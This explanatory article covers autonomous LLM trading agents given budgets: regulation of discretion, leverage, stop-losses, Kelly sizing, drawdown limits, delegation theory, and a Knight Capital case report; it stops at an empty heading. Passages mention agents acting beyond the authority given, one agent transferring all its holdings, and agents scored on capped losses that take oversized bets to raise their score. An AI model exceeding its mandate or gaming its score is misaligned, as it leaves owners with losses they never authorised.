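# From AI advice to AI trading: giving an autonomous agent a budget in financial markets

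## What changes when a system trades instead of advising

A trading agent is a computer program that decides which financial assets to buy and sell, and places the orders without asking a person each time. Banks and funds have used such programs for decades, a practice called algorithmic trading. In newer agents, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) makes the decisions. It takes in news, company accounts and prices, reasons about them in text, and sends orders through software that connects it to a broker, the firm that carries out a customer's trades. During 2026, several American brokers, including Robinhood and Coinbase, began letting these newer agents trade in customers' accounts, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*

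In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, an executive at the American broker regulator FINRA, uses the term "trade execution agents" for systems that analyse the market, form a strategy and carry out transactions "with varying levels of human oversight". The amount of oversight can differ greatly even when the model and its forecast are the same. One owner may have to act before any trade happens, while another looks at the results once a month.

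### One trade, from signal to settlement

A trade begins with a signal, which is information that bears on a price, such as a company's earnings report. An analyst or a model turns the signal into a recommendation, such as buying 20 shares at around $100. The next step is deciding whether to follow it. If the answer is yes, the recommendation becomes an order, an instruction to the broker that states the asset, the quantity and whether to buy or sell. A market order trades at whatever price is available, while a limit order trades only at a stated price or better.

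An order is executed when it is matched with someone willing to take the other side, which creates a contract. The price may have moved by then. A buyer who expected to pay $100 and paid $100.10 has had slippage of 10 basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. Cash and shares change hands later, at settlement, which for American shares is one business day after execution. The buyer bears any gain or loss from execution onwards, so it is too late to reconsider at settlement.

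*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of trading agents and related tools and describes the software version of this path as a loop. The system gathers market information, draws on stored experience, reasons its way to a candidate action, converts it into an order under risk constraints, and uses the outcome in its next decision. When the system only advises, a person is part of the loop. Some studies gave the later stages little attention. Of the 80 studies in which a system produced tradable actions and researchers tracked the results, only 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and 47 specified how orders would execute.

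A person's consent can enter this path at several places. Four arrangements cover most of the practical range.

| Arrangement | What the person agrees to | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Each trade, by placing the order personally | No trade happens |
| Approval of each trade | Each order, after the system has prepared it | No trade happens |
| Action within a mandate | A goal, a list of permitted assets and a set of limits, agreed in advance | Trading continues inside the limits |
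| Full discretion | A goal and a sum of money, agreed in advance | Trading continues, in whatever assets and sizes the system selects |

The right-hand column is the most useful test of which arrangement an owner has, because an app labelled an assistant may still trade when the owner ignores it.

### Where the law draws the line

European law mainly distinguishes between trades that are each approved and trades made within a mandate. *Article 4 Definitions*, from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gives the relevant definitions from MiFID II, the EU's principal law on investment services. Investment advice means "the provision of personal recommendations to a client" about one or more transactions. Portfolio management means running each client's investments at the manager's discretion, under a mandate from that client. Because the second definition already includes a mandate, the table's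 last two rows fall in the same category, though they differ in how much the mandate rules out.

Services are hardest to classify when a client could step in but does not have to. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading* (2023) covers several such cases in copy trading, a service in which a customer's account automatically repeats someone else's trades. Under the briefing, a service that executes trades with no further action from the client is portfolio management, even if the client has a few minutes to reject each trade before it goes through. Approving a batch of future trades does not count as consent to each one, and neither does setting a stop-loss, an order that closes a position once its loss reaches a chosen level. A client who can cap the leverage or close positions by hand has probably still handed over discretion. The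 briefing does not bind national supervisors, but the classification matters to firms because a portfolio manager needs authorisation for that service, must check that the trades suit the client, and should be able to show controls that keep them within the mandate. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) extends the same classification to crypto-assets.

Under the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a person exercises "investment discretion" over an account if they have authority to decide what it buys or sells, or if they in fact make those decisions "even though some other person may have responsibility" for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can also extend the definition by rule to other influence over purchases and sales. The second condition matters for anyone who keeps a nominal right to decide but never uses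 it.

Brokers face a narrower rule. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires the customer to authorise named individuals in writing to use discretion, and requires the firm to review such accounts often for trades that are too large or too frequent. The rule exempts a broker who has an order for a definite amount of a specified security and chooses only the price or time of the trade. That exemption normally lasts only until the end of the business day. In American brokerage practice, discretion therefore mainly means choosing what to trade and how much, rather than when or at what price.

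Whether a program falls under European rules on algorithmic trading depends on which parts of an order it decides. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) excludes a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. It includes a program that sets any parameter of the order other than routing, such as timing or price, even if a trader must authorise the order before it is sent. A firm that lets clients approve each trade could therefore be treated as advising them and still have to meet every requirement for algorithmic trading. Approval protects clients from trades they did not want, while the algorithmic trading rules protect the market from machine errors, which a hurried approval does little to prevent.

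These definitions all assume a person or firm acting for a client, so they fit poorly when someone connects a language-model agent to their own account. The Exchange Act defines a "person" as a natural person, a company or a government body. Software is not on the list, so legally the discretion would presumably have to belong to whoever is behind the software. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC's chairman about brokers that let agents trade for retail customers. According to Finder, their letter asks when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* reports that in Sweden a licensed firm that manages money by algorithm owes its customers a suitability check and a complaints procedure. No supervisor is responsible for an agent that savers build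 for themselves, so those savers hand over discretion in practice without being owed the duties that normally come with it.

### What execution adds to a mistake

When a system only gives advice, a person has a chance to catch its mistakes before acting on them. They may notice that the figures are a year old, or that the proposed purchase is larger than the account. People miss such things, and those who follow advice without reading it get little protection, but even the chance to check disappears when the system places the order itself. In February 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead transferred its entire holdings, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*. More generally, FINRA's *GenAI* lists as a risk that AI agents may act beyond the authority the user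 gave or intended to give.

An agent that trades quickly can repeat the same error many times a day. The regular American trading day lasts six and a half hours, so an agent that re-examines the market every minute has 390 chances to act on the same misreading. Unless its inputs change, there is no reason to expect it to reach a different answer the second time. Asking the owner to approve each order is a poor remedy at that pace, because nobody reads 390 orders a day carefully. Requiring approval also prevents the agent from selling at three in the morning while the owner is asleep.

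Trades also change the account that the next decision starts from. After a mistaken purchase, the account holds a position, an amount of an asset whose gains and losses belong to the owner. If an agent buys a share at $100 because faulty data put its fair price at $120, a fall to $95 makes the share look even cheaper, and the agent may buy more. An adviser with the same data would repeat a bad suggestion, but the agent's second purchase would enlarge the bad position and leave less money to absorb the loss.

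A completed trade can rarely be cancelled. Exchanges cancel some trades made at plainly erroneous prices, but a purchase made for a bad reason is still a valid contract. The owner can only sell the asset at whatever price buyers now offer. Buyers normally offer a little less than sellers ask, so the owner loses that difference, called the spread, even if the market has not moved. There is usually no procedure for reversing a completed cryptocurrency transfer.

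### Five things called a budget

"You have $10,000 to trade with" sounds like a complete instruction. It settles one quantity and leaves four others open.

A budget sets how much money the agent may draw on. It does not cap position size, the value of what the agent holds, which can be several times larger than the budget if the agent trades with borrowed money. A cap on each order does not limit the position either, because ten permitted orders of $2,000 make a position of $20,000.

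The permitted loss is another separate figure. An owner might commit $10,000 and want trading to stop after losing $500. The owner also has to say where the loss is measured from. If the account rises from $10,000 to $12,000 and then falls to $10,500, it is still in profit, but its drawdown, the fall from its highest point, is 12.5 per cent. A 10 per cent drawdown limit would have stopped trading, but a limit measured from the starting sum would not.

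Limits on the number of orders matter because trading costs can drain an account even when the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent has a $10,000 account, and buying and then selling that amount of shares costs 10 basis points in fees and slippage, or $10. If the agent does this 40 times a day, it spends $400 a day, or 4 per cent of the account. FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts covers the frequency of trades as well as their size, largely for this reason.

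Finally, a time limit can apply to how long the agent's authority lasts or to how long it may keep a position open. Ending the authority does not close the positions, so an owner who switches off an agent on Friday evening may still own everything it bought that afternoon.

### Why a trading budget is unlike a research budget

People often give AI agents budgets for other work, and the habits they form there transfer badly to trading. A laboratory might give an agent $500 of computing time to test ideas for a new material. If every idea fails, the laboratory has spent $500 and learned that those ideas fail. Usually, the laboratory can lose only what it spends, and stopping the agent stops the spending, though there are exceptions, such as damaged equipment or a cloud service that bills past the limit.

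A trading agent exchanges its budget for assets rather than using it up in this way, and the value of those assets keeps changing even if the agent does nothing more. An owner who pays for ordinary shares in full can lose no more than the purchase price. Leverage, which is the size of a position divided by the owner's own money behind it, removes that limit. At 5 times leverage, each 1 per cent move in the price changes the owner's money by 5 per cent. Short selling, in which a trader borrows an asset, sells it and must buy it back later, has no limit on losses because the price can keep rising.

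A broker who lends money for a position also has a stake in the outcome, and so requires the customer to keep a minimum amount of their own money behind it, called the margin. If losses bring the account below that minimum, the broker can liquidate the position, which means closing it even if the owner would rather wait.

### The same mistake, as advice and as an order

Suppose an agent mistakes last year's earnings report for this year's and predicts that a $100 share will rise. The account holds $10,000 and can trade at five times leverage. American brokers ordinarily lend small customers less than that against shares held overnight, but cryptocurrency and commodity contracts routinely allow it, and the arithmetic is the same.

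If the system only advises, its mistake is a message telling the owner to borrow $40,000 and buy 500 shares. The owner may check the date on the report, delete the message, and lose nothing. Or the owner may miss the date but decide against the loan, and buy 100 shares with the $10,000 in the account. The advice still does harm in that case, but the owner chose the size of the purchase and so limited the harm.

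Now give the agent a mandate that permits 5 times leverage and caps each order at $10,000, a figure the owner thinks of as "the budget". The agent sends five orders for 100 shares. Each one passes the cap. Within seconds the account holds $50,000 of shares against a $40,000 loan, and slippage of 10 basis points would already have cost $50, half a per cent of the owner's money. Leaving such costs and any interest aside, the owner's money then stands as follows if the price falls and the position is still open:

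| Share price | Advice declined | 100 shares, no borrowing | 500 shares at 5 times leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | $10,000 | $9,600 | $8,000 |
| $90 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| $80 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| $75 | $10,000 | $7,500 | −$2,500 |

The middle column separates the effect of acting on the mistake from the effect of leverage. At a share price of $96, acting on the mistake loses $400, and leverage increases that loss to $2,000. Leverage would have multiplied a gain by the same factor, which is why traders use it. In the bottom row, the owner owes the broker $2,500 unless the contract forbids a negative balance.

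In a gradual decline, the broker would sell the shares before that. If the margin requirement is 10 per cent of the position's value, the sale happens when the share price falls to about $88.89, and leaves roughly $4,444. If the price then climbs back to $100, the owner who bought 100 shares without borrowing has $10,000 again, but the leveraged account still has $4,444 because it no longer holds any shares.

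## Theory: what a budget and a loss limit can guarantee

### Leverage and the point of liquidation

The price of $88.89 at which the broker sold out the leveraged account comes from a short calculation. Let L be the leverage and count the owner's own money as 1, so that the position is worth L and the loan is L − 1. If the price falls by a fraction d, the position is worth L(1 − d) and the owner's money shrinks to 1 − Ld. That reaches zero when d = 1/L. The broker acts earlier, when the owner's money drops to a required share m of the position's value. Setting 1 − Ld equal to mL(1 − d) and solving for d gives

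d = (1 − mL) / (L(1 − m)).

With L = 5 and m = 10 per cent, d is 11.1 per cent, which means a fall from $100 to $88.89 a share. The table applies the formula to other accounts. Its first row uses the 1997 margin rules for an American company's account, which Thorp (2006) describes in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. The margin requirements in the other rows are illustrative.

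| Leverage | Margin required | Fall that triggers liquidation | Owner's money left at that price | Fall that leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 28.6% | 42.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 5% | 5.3% | 47.4% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 48.7% | 5% |

At 20 times leverage, a fall that many cryptocurrencies make on an ordinary day costs the owner half the account.

Leverage also rises without any new trade when the price falls, because the loan stays the same size. In October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 23 per cent in a day. Thorp calculates that an account with 2 times leverage before that fall would have had 2.85 times after it. To reduce it, the owner would have had to sell during the crash.

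### When the price jumps past the stop

Suppose the owner of those 500 shares, bought at $100, sets a stop-loss at $98 and expects to lose at most $1,000. The stop-loss doesn't guarantee a buyer at $98. If the shares close at $99 and open the next morning at $85 after bad news, they sell at about $85 and the owner loses about $7,500. A stop-limit order, which does not sell below a stated price, would leave the owner holding the shares. The broker's forced sale can also happen at a much lower price than intended, so a leveraged account can end up below zero.

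The size of the position still limits the loss after a jump. An owner who can afford to lose $1,000 and wants protection against an overnight fall of 25 per cent can hold at most $1,000 / 0.25 = $4,000 of the asset. This protection depends on a guess about the largest jump, unless the owner has paid in full and can afford to lose the whole purchase price.

An owner who wants to test a stop-loss needs simulated prices that can jump past the stop level. Making smooth prices more volatile does not reveal this problem. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) studies portfolios that move money out of a risky asset as their value nears a floor. It compares a smooth price, with volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of 20 per cent a year, with one that also makes occasional jumps. The smooth price needed a volatility of 62 per cent to produce the same expected loss below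 the floor as the price with jumps, and the other results then looked nothing like the original market.

### What a faulty agent loses before someone stops it

A faulty agent keeps trading until a person or another program stops it. Its loss by then is roughly

order value × orders per minute × adverse move per order × minutes until someone stops it.

Suppose an agent buys and sells in a loop, placing ten $5,000 orders a minute and losing 20 basis points on each to the spread and slippage. It loses $100 a minute, so an owner who notices after half an hour has lost $3,000. At that rate a $10,000 account lasts 100 minutes, so the owner could lose all of it overnight. A cap on position size would not help, because the agent never holds more than $5,000 of anything.

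If the agent keeps buying while the price falls, each order adds to a position that is already losing money, and the loss accelerates. In a steady decline, the loss grows with the square of the time, so doubling the reaction time makes it four times as large.

According to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-speed Trading Environment* (2010), high-frequency trading programs can send thousands of order messages a second, so a person who reacts within ten seconds is still tens of thousands of messages late. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost roughly $10 million a minute in August 2012. A later Chicago Fed study, summarised in IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012), lists controls that could have prevented that loss, each acting on a different part of the formula. A cap on orders per period limits the rate, and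 a position limit bounds what can accumulate. A profit-and-loss limit or a kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops new ones at once, shortens the reaction time. A pre-trade control, an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market, needs no reaction time but can only catch errors that its designer anticipated.

### Why a daily limit needs a cumulative one

A daily loss limit resets each trading day, so it does not cap the total loss. An agent that loses 2 per cent of the account every day never exceeds a 2 per cent limit, but after 25 trading days the account holds only 0.98²⁵ = 60.3 per cent of its original value and would need to gain 66 per cent to recover.

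Adding a cumulative limit of 10 per cent stops this agent on the sixth day. After five days it has lost 9.6 per cent, so on day six the software should let it lose only the remaining 0.4 per cent of the original sum, not another 2 per cent of what is left. If the software applies the two limits separately, the account can exceed the cumulative limit by nearly a full day's loss.

Restarting the agent weakens a cumulative limit in the same way. If the owner grants a new 10 per cent allowance after each stop, five stops leave 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of the money, slightly less than under the daily limit. A cumulative limit works only if the owner decides, when it is reached, whether the agent should trade at all.

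### How much to bet

Staking everything on every favourable bet maximises the average outcome, but the bettor loses everything at the first failure. The Kelly rule, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, instead maximises the long-run growth rate of the bettor's money. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, the bettor stakes the fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth. If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the bettor stakes 2 per cent on heads.

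For a financial asset, the Kelly fraction is approximately the expected return above the interest rate, divided by the variance of the return. Thorp calculates it for the S&P 500 using rough historical figures of an 11 per cent return, 6 per cent interest and 15 per cent volatility. The result is 0.05 / 0.0225, or 2.22 times leverage. Small errors in the inputs change this result substantially. If borrowing costs 8 per cent instead of 6, it drops to 1.33.

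An owner will also want to know how far the account may fall. For someone who always bets k times the Kelly amount, with k below 2, Thorp gives the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of starting wealth as x^(2/k − 1). The growth rate is k(2 − k) times that of full Kelly. Neither formula includes interest.

| Bet, as a multiple of Kelly | Growth relative to full Kelly | Chance of ever losing 20% | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of ever losing 90% |
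|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 21% | 0.8% | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 93% | 79% | 46% |

Betting half the Kelly amount gives up a quarter of the growth rate and cuts the chance of ever losing half the money from one in two to one in eight. Betting 1.5 times the Kelly amount grows the money no faster than betting half, and is much riskier. At twice the Kelly amount, the growth rate is zero.

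These chances are for falls measured from the starting sum. A drawdown limit is much easier to break because drawdown is measured from the highest value reached so far. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives the example of a coin that wins 99 per cent of the time, on which full Kelly stakes 98 per cent of wealth. A single loss is then a 98 per cent drawdown, and the chance of at least one loss in 252 flips, about the number of trading days in a year, is 92 per cent.

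The formulas also assume that the bettor knows the true edge. If the true edge is half the estimate, a bettor who stakes full Kelly on the estimate is betting twice the correct Kelly amount and can expect no growth. Thorp argues that estimates of excess returns in the stock market tend to be too high, partly because methods that worked on past data may only have fitted that data, and partly because successful methods attract competitors. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) corrects for estimation error by multiplying the Kelly bet by s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the strength of the real edge and τ² is the error in estimating it. When the two are equal, the right bet is half Kelly.

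An owner can also start from the loss they are willing to risk. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) maximises growth while capping the chance of a given loss, for instance at most a 10 per cent chance of losing more than 30 per cent. In Thorp's formula, that cap means betting about 0.27 times the Kelly amount, which gives a little under half of the maximum growth. The cap is a probability that depends on the model of returns being right, and it does not replace a hard limit enforced by software outside the agent.

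### When a stop-loss pays

A stop-loss can lower a strategy's average return, though many traders treat it as free protection. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, calculate the effect of a rule that moves all the money into a safe asset once losses over a recent period pass a threshold, and moves it back after a high enough return. The change in average return equals the share of time spent out of the market multiplied by how much more the safe asset earns in that time than the strategy would have.

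If returns follow a random walk, so that past returns carry no information about the next one, a loss limit always lowers the expected return. For example, if a strategy earns 5 percentage points a year more than cash and the rule keeps the money out one-fifth of the time, the rule lowers the return by 1 point a year. It may well reduce volatility, but investing less from the start would also do that.

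Momentum can reverse this result, because a loss then makes further losses more likely. It does so if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as large as the strategy's Sharpe ratio over the same period. The Sharpe ratio is the strategy's average return above cash divided by its volatility. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the monthly correlation would have to be at least 0.29, which is high for most markets. Where prices tend to bounce back after a fall, a stop sells just before the recovery.

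Kaminski and Lo also consider a market that switches between a good state and a bad one. Suppose a strategy earns 12 per cent a year in the good state and loses 8 per cent in the bad one, while cash pays 4 per cent. The stop raises the average return if the market is in the bad state for more than (12 − 4)/(12 + 8) = 40 per cent of the time the strategy spends in cash.

This case is probably the most useful to the owner of a trading agent, because the agent itself may have broken. If a working agent earns 10 per cent and a broken one loses 50 per cent, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 per cent. A stop with many false alarms is still worth having, provided someone uses the pause to check whether the agent is broken.

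Kaminski and Lo tested the rule on American share and Treasury-note futures from 1993 to 2011. Stops operating over days or weeks lowered returns at most settings. Those operating over a month or longer did better, and one version raised the return by 1.5 percentage points and cut volatility by 5. The test ignored trading costs, and the "safe" asset was ten-year Treasury notes, which tended to rise when shares fell, so some of the improvement may have come from the bonds. Dai (2021), in a thesis on American shares, found that stops reduced risk, especially in falling markets, but gave lower average returns than an optimised portfolio. These results don't support very tight stops on an agent that trades all day. The performance of a bracket, which attaches both a profit target and a stop to each new position, depends on the same properties of prices.

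### Trading under a drawdown limit

A stop-loss leaves the position at full size until it sells. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) derives a more gradual rule for an investor with a fixed drawdown limit. The amount in risky assets should be proportional to the surplus, which is the account's current value minus its floor (the lowest value the limit allows).

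An account's highest value is $10,000, its floor is $9,000, and the agent may hold three times the surplus above the floor in risky assets. The agent therefore starts with $3,000 in them. If the account falls to $9,500, the agent may hold $1,500, and at $9,100 only $300. If the account rises to a new high of $11,000, the floor rises to $9,900 and the limit becomes $3,300. If prices move without jumps and the agent adjusts its holdings continuously, the account never falls below the floor.

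A sudden price drop can still break the guarantee. An agent that holds three times its surplus in an asset loses the whole surplus if the price falls by a third before it can trade. At ten times the surplus, a 10% drop is enough. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) simulates a related strategy, with a multiple of ten, on the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2013. The 2008 crash wiped out the surplus. The index recovered from early 2009, but the strategy never bought shares again because its shareholding was set as a multiple of the surplus, which was now zero.

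*The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) proves that the rule no longer gives the best long-run growth when an agent trades at intervals, as any real agent does. The rule is still useful for shrinking positions before a limit forces a sale. However, the owner has to decide in advance what to do with an agent that has kept to its limit but has almost nothing left to trade with.

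### Capping an agent or approving its trades

Economists have a theory of when to delegate a decision within limits and when to keep it. In this theory, a principal depends on an agent who knows more but has somewhat different aims, and cannot correct those aims by paying according to results. The principal instead chooses which actions to permit. Permitting a wider range makes more use of the agent's knowledge but gives the agent more room to pursue its own aims. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, credit Bengt Holmström with the first analysis, in 1977.

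In a small example with the same structure, the best size for a position is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. Only the agent can see the best size, but it always prefers $2,000 more. With full discretion, it makes every position $2,000 too large. If the owner ignores the agent and always invests $5,000, the average error is $2,500. If the owner caps the agent at $8,000, the error is still $2,000 whenever the best size is below $6,000, but above that it averages only $1,000. The overall average is then $1,600, the lowest possible with any cap. An agent with a stronger bias needs a lower cap, and once it prefers an extra $5,000 or more, the owner loses nothing by ignoring it and fixing the size.

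If the owner can work out the right size of each trade independently, approving every trade removes the error entirely. Each check takes time, but it is worthwhile for a few large decisions. Approval adds much less if the owner knows only what the agent reports. The owner might subtract $2,000 from every proposal, but an agent that pursues its own aim would then propose $2,000 more. A cap still limits the agent in that case, because it does not depend on what the agent reports.

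Amador and Bagwell work out when a simple cap is the best arrangement. If the agent is always biased towards larger actions, and the gap between its interests and the principal's depends only on the action taken, a cap is best under two further conditions. The first is that situations calling for large actions are at least as common as those calling for small ones. The second is that the agent's welfare function is at most twice as sharply curved as the principal's. The first condition may fail in trading, because good reasons for very large trades are presumably rarer than good reasons for small ones, but Amador and Bagwell also find cases where a cap remains best when large actions are rarer. They also allow for burdensome exceptions, such as having to complete a difficult procedure before exceeding the cap. In their application to import tariffs, they give conditions under which the best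 agreement uses no such exceptions. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the analysis to tariff-negotiation authority under American law.

The theory fits trading agents imperfectly because it assumes that the agent is better informed than the principal, and a language model that has misread a report is worse informed. A cap limits the damage in both cases, but the argument for giving the agent any discretion only holds if the agent has useful information.

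### Risk-taking when losses are capped

The bias towards large positions can come from how an owner or developer scores the agent. Suppose a developer scores a trading agent on its profits but caps the recorded loss on each trade at $200, assuming that a stop-loss will always work. The owner still bears the full loss. The agent can choose between a safe trade that earns $100 and a trade with even odds of winning or losing.

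| Trade | Owner's average result | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain of $100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Fair flip, win or lose $1,000 | $0 | +$400 |
| Fair flip, win or lose $2,000 | $0 | +$900 |
| Flip for $2,000 that wins 45% of the time | −$200 | +$790 |

In the second row, the score is half of $1,000 minus half of $200. Doubling the stake raises the possible gain but not the recorded loss, so an agent that maximises its score bets as much as it can, even on an unfavourable coin.

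This matters even if nobody pays the language model a bonus. Training that rewards gains more than it penalises losses has the same effect. So does trying several agents for a month and keeping the one with the highest return, because if none of them has any skill, the winner will usually be one that made large bets. An agent close to a permanent cut-off has a similar incentive, because a big win would keep it running and a big loss would only end a run that was nearly over anyway. Recording losses in full removes the distortion in the table, and a hard limit on position size limits the remaining distortion.

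### Experimenting on a budget

An owner may not know which of several strategies works, and has to spend money to find out. Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull earns something and gives information, so the player must divide pulls between the machine that looks best and those that might be better. The "bandits with knapsacks" model, from *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013), adds budgets. In *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020), the player starts with a fixed amount of each resource, and play ends at a set time or when the player has used more than that amount of any resource. For a trading agent, the machines could be strategies, and the resources could be fees, the number of orders and the permitted loss.

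With a budget, the best plan may be a mixture of strategies. Suppose there is time for 100 trades and the fee budget is $200. Strategy A earns $3 a trade and uses $3 in fees, while B earns $2 and uses $1. Using only A exhausts the budget after about 67 trades and earns $200. Using only B also earns $200 and leaves half the budget unspent. Fifty trades of each earn $250. A learning program has to find this mixture without knowing the figures in advance. One standard method rates each strategy optimistically, near the top of the range its results so far allow, and narrows that range as evidence arrives.

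The basic model suits fees better than losses, because a fee is spent for good, while a trading loss may reverse and an open position keeps changing in value after the "pull" is over. The standard version also assumes that each machine's odds stay fixed, which may not hold in markets. Play stops only after a resource has been overspent, so the last trade can take the account past its loss limit. The owner therefore has to hold back a reserve large enough to cover one bad trade.

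Owners can easily underestimate the cost of learning which strategy works. If each trial trade costs $10 and the owner sets aside $500 to compare five strategies, each strategy gets ten trades. That is enough to identify a strategy that fails constantly, but rarely enough to distinguish a slightly profitable strategy from a slightly unprofitable one.

### How long a record must run

An owner can use the annualised Sharpe ratio to estimate roughly how long a trading record must be to count as evidence of more than luck. The ratio times the square root of the number of years is the t-statistic, which measures how far the average return lies from zero compared with its likely error. By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 is enough, so the record must run for about (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years. That is four years for a Sharpe ratio of 1, sixteen years for 0.5 and one year for 2. For a single month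 to be enough, the ratio would have to be almost 7.

An agent whose true Sharpe ratio is 1 will have an average t-statistic of 2 after four years, so it will fall short of 2 about half the time. It needs nine years to have an 84 per cent chance of reaching 2. Trading more often does not shorten the wait if the annual Sharpe ratio stays the same. Lo (2002) warns in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that multiplying a monthly ratio by the square root of 12 gives the wrong annual ratio when returns are correlated from month to month.

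Choosing the best of several agents weakens the evidence further. One agent without skill has about a 2 per cent chance of a t-statistic above 2. The chance that at least one exceeds 2 is 37 per cent among twenty such agents working independently, and 90 per cent among a hundred. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, recommend a "deflated" ratio that corrects for the number of strategies tried. An owner who sees only the best agent's results cannot make that correction.

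A track record can also miss rare large losses. A strategy might gain 1 per cent in most months but have a 2 per cent chance each month of losing 60 per cent. It would lose money on average, yet it would have a 62 per cent chance of going two years without a losing month. Bailey and López de Prado show how to calculate the length of record needed when returns are lopsided in this way, and such a strategy needs a longer record than the simple formula suggests.

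These are reasons not to raise an agent's budget after a few good months. Suppose a $10,000 account gains 20 per cent, the owner adds another $12,000, and the agent then loses 20 per cent. Without the added money, the account would have ended at $9,600, a loss of $400. With it, the owner has put in $22,000 and has $19,200 left, a loss of $2,800. The agent's percentage returns are the same in both cases, but the owner had more money invested when the agent lost.

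A few weeks of trading can still give a fair idea of slippage and fees at the current order size. They also provide evidence on whether the agent follows a soft instruction, meaning a limit stated only in the text given to the model. If the agent places 300 orders without a violation, and those orders are independent and typical of later ones, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. When the provider replaces the model, both the order count and the four-year period start again.

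## Case reports: automated trading that went wrong

### Knight Capital: old code and an unconnected limit

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that its customers had not ordered. It lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions. The trouble began with an incomplete software update. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the regulator's case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

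The update was for Knight's order router. If a customer wanted to buy 5,000 shares, the router split this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges until it had bought the full amount. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which started that morning. It intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

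Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. The function could no longer stop by itself, but it stayed off for seven years. In late July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed.

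On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but could not pass this information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. By the end, Knight owned $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion in 74 others. It accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent.

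Knight did have controls, several of which covered something close to this failure.

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The customers' orders were correct, and the error arose in the router itself |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction |
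| A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | Knight had not linked the limit to the software that sent orders |
| A screen that displayed the firm's positions | It raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The $2 million limit could have made the largest difference. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that blocked orders would have taken effect almost at once. A limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary business, because the account collected positions from several sources. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in about a minute and a half.

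Staff also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them as they arrived.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up soon after the opening, but could not tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers started running Power Peg as well. The fault was in the previous version, so going back to it made the problem worse, although doing so is a reasonable first response to a failed update.

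Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the gap. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight also listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the market access rule, a US rule on the controls that brokers must have.

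### A volume target with no limit on price or time

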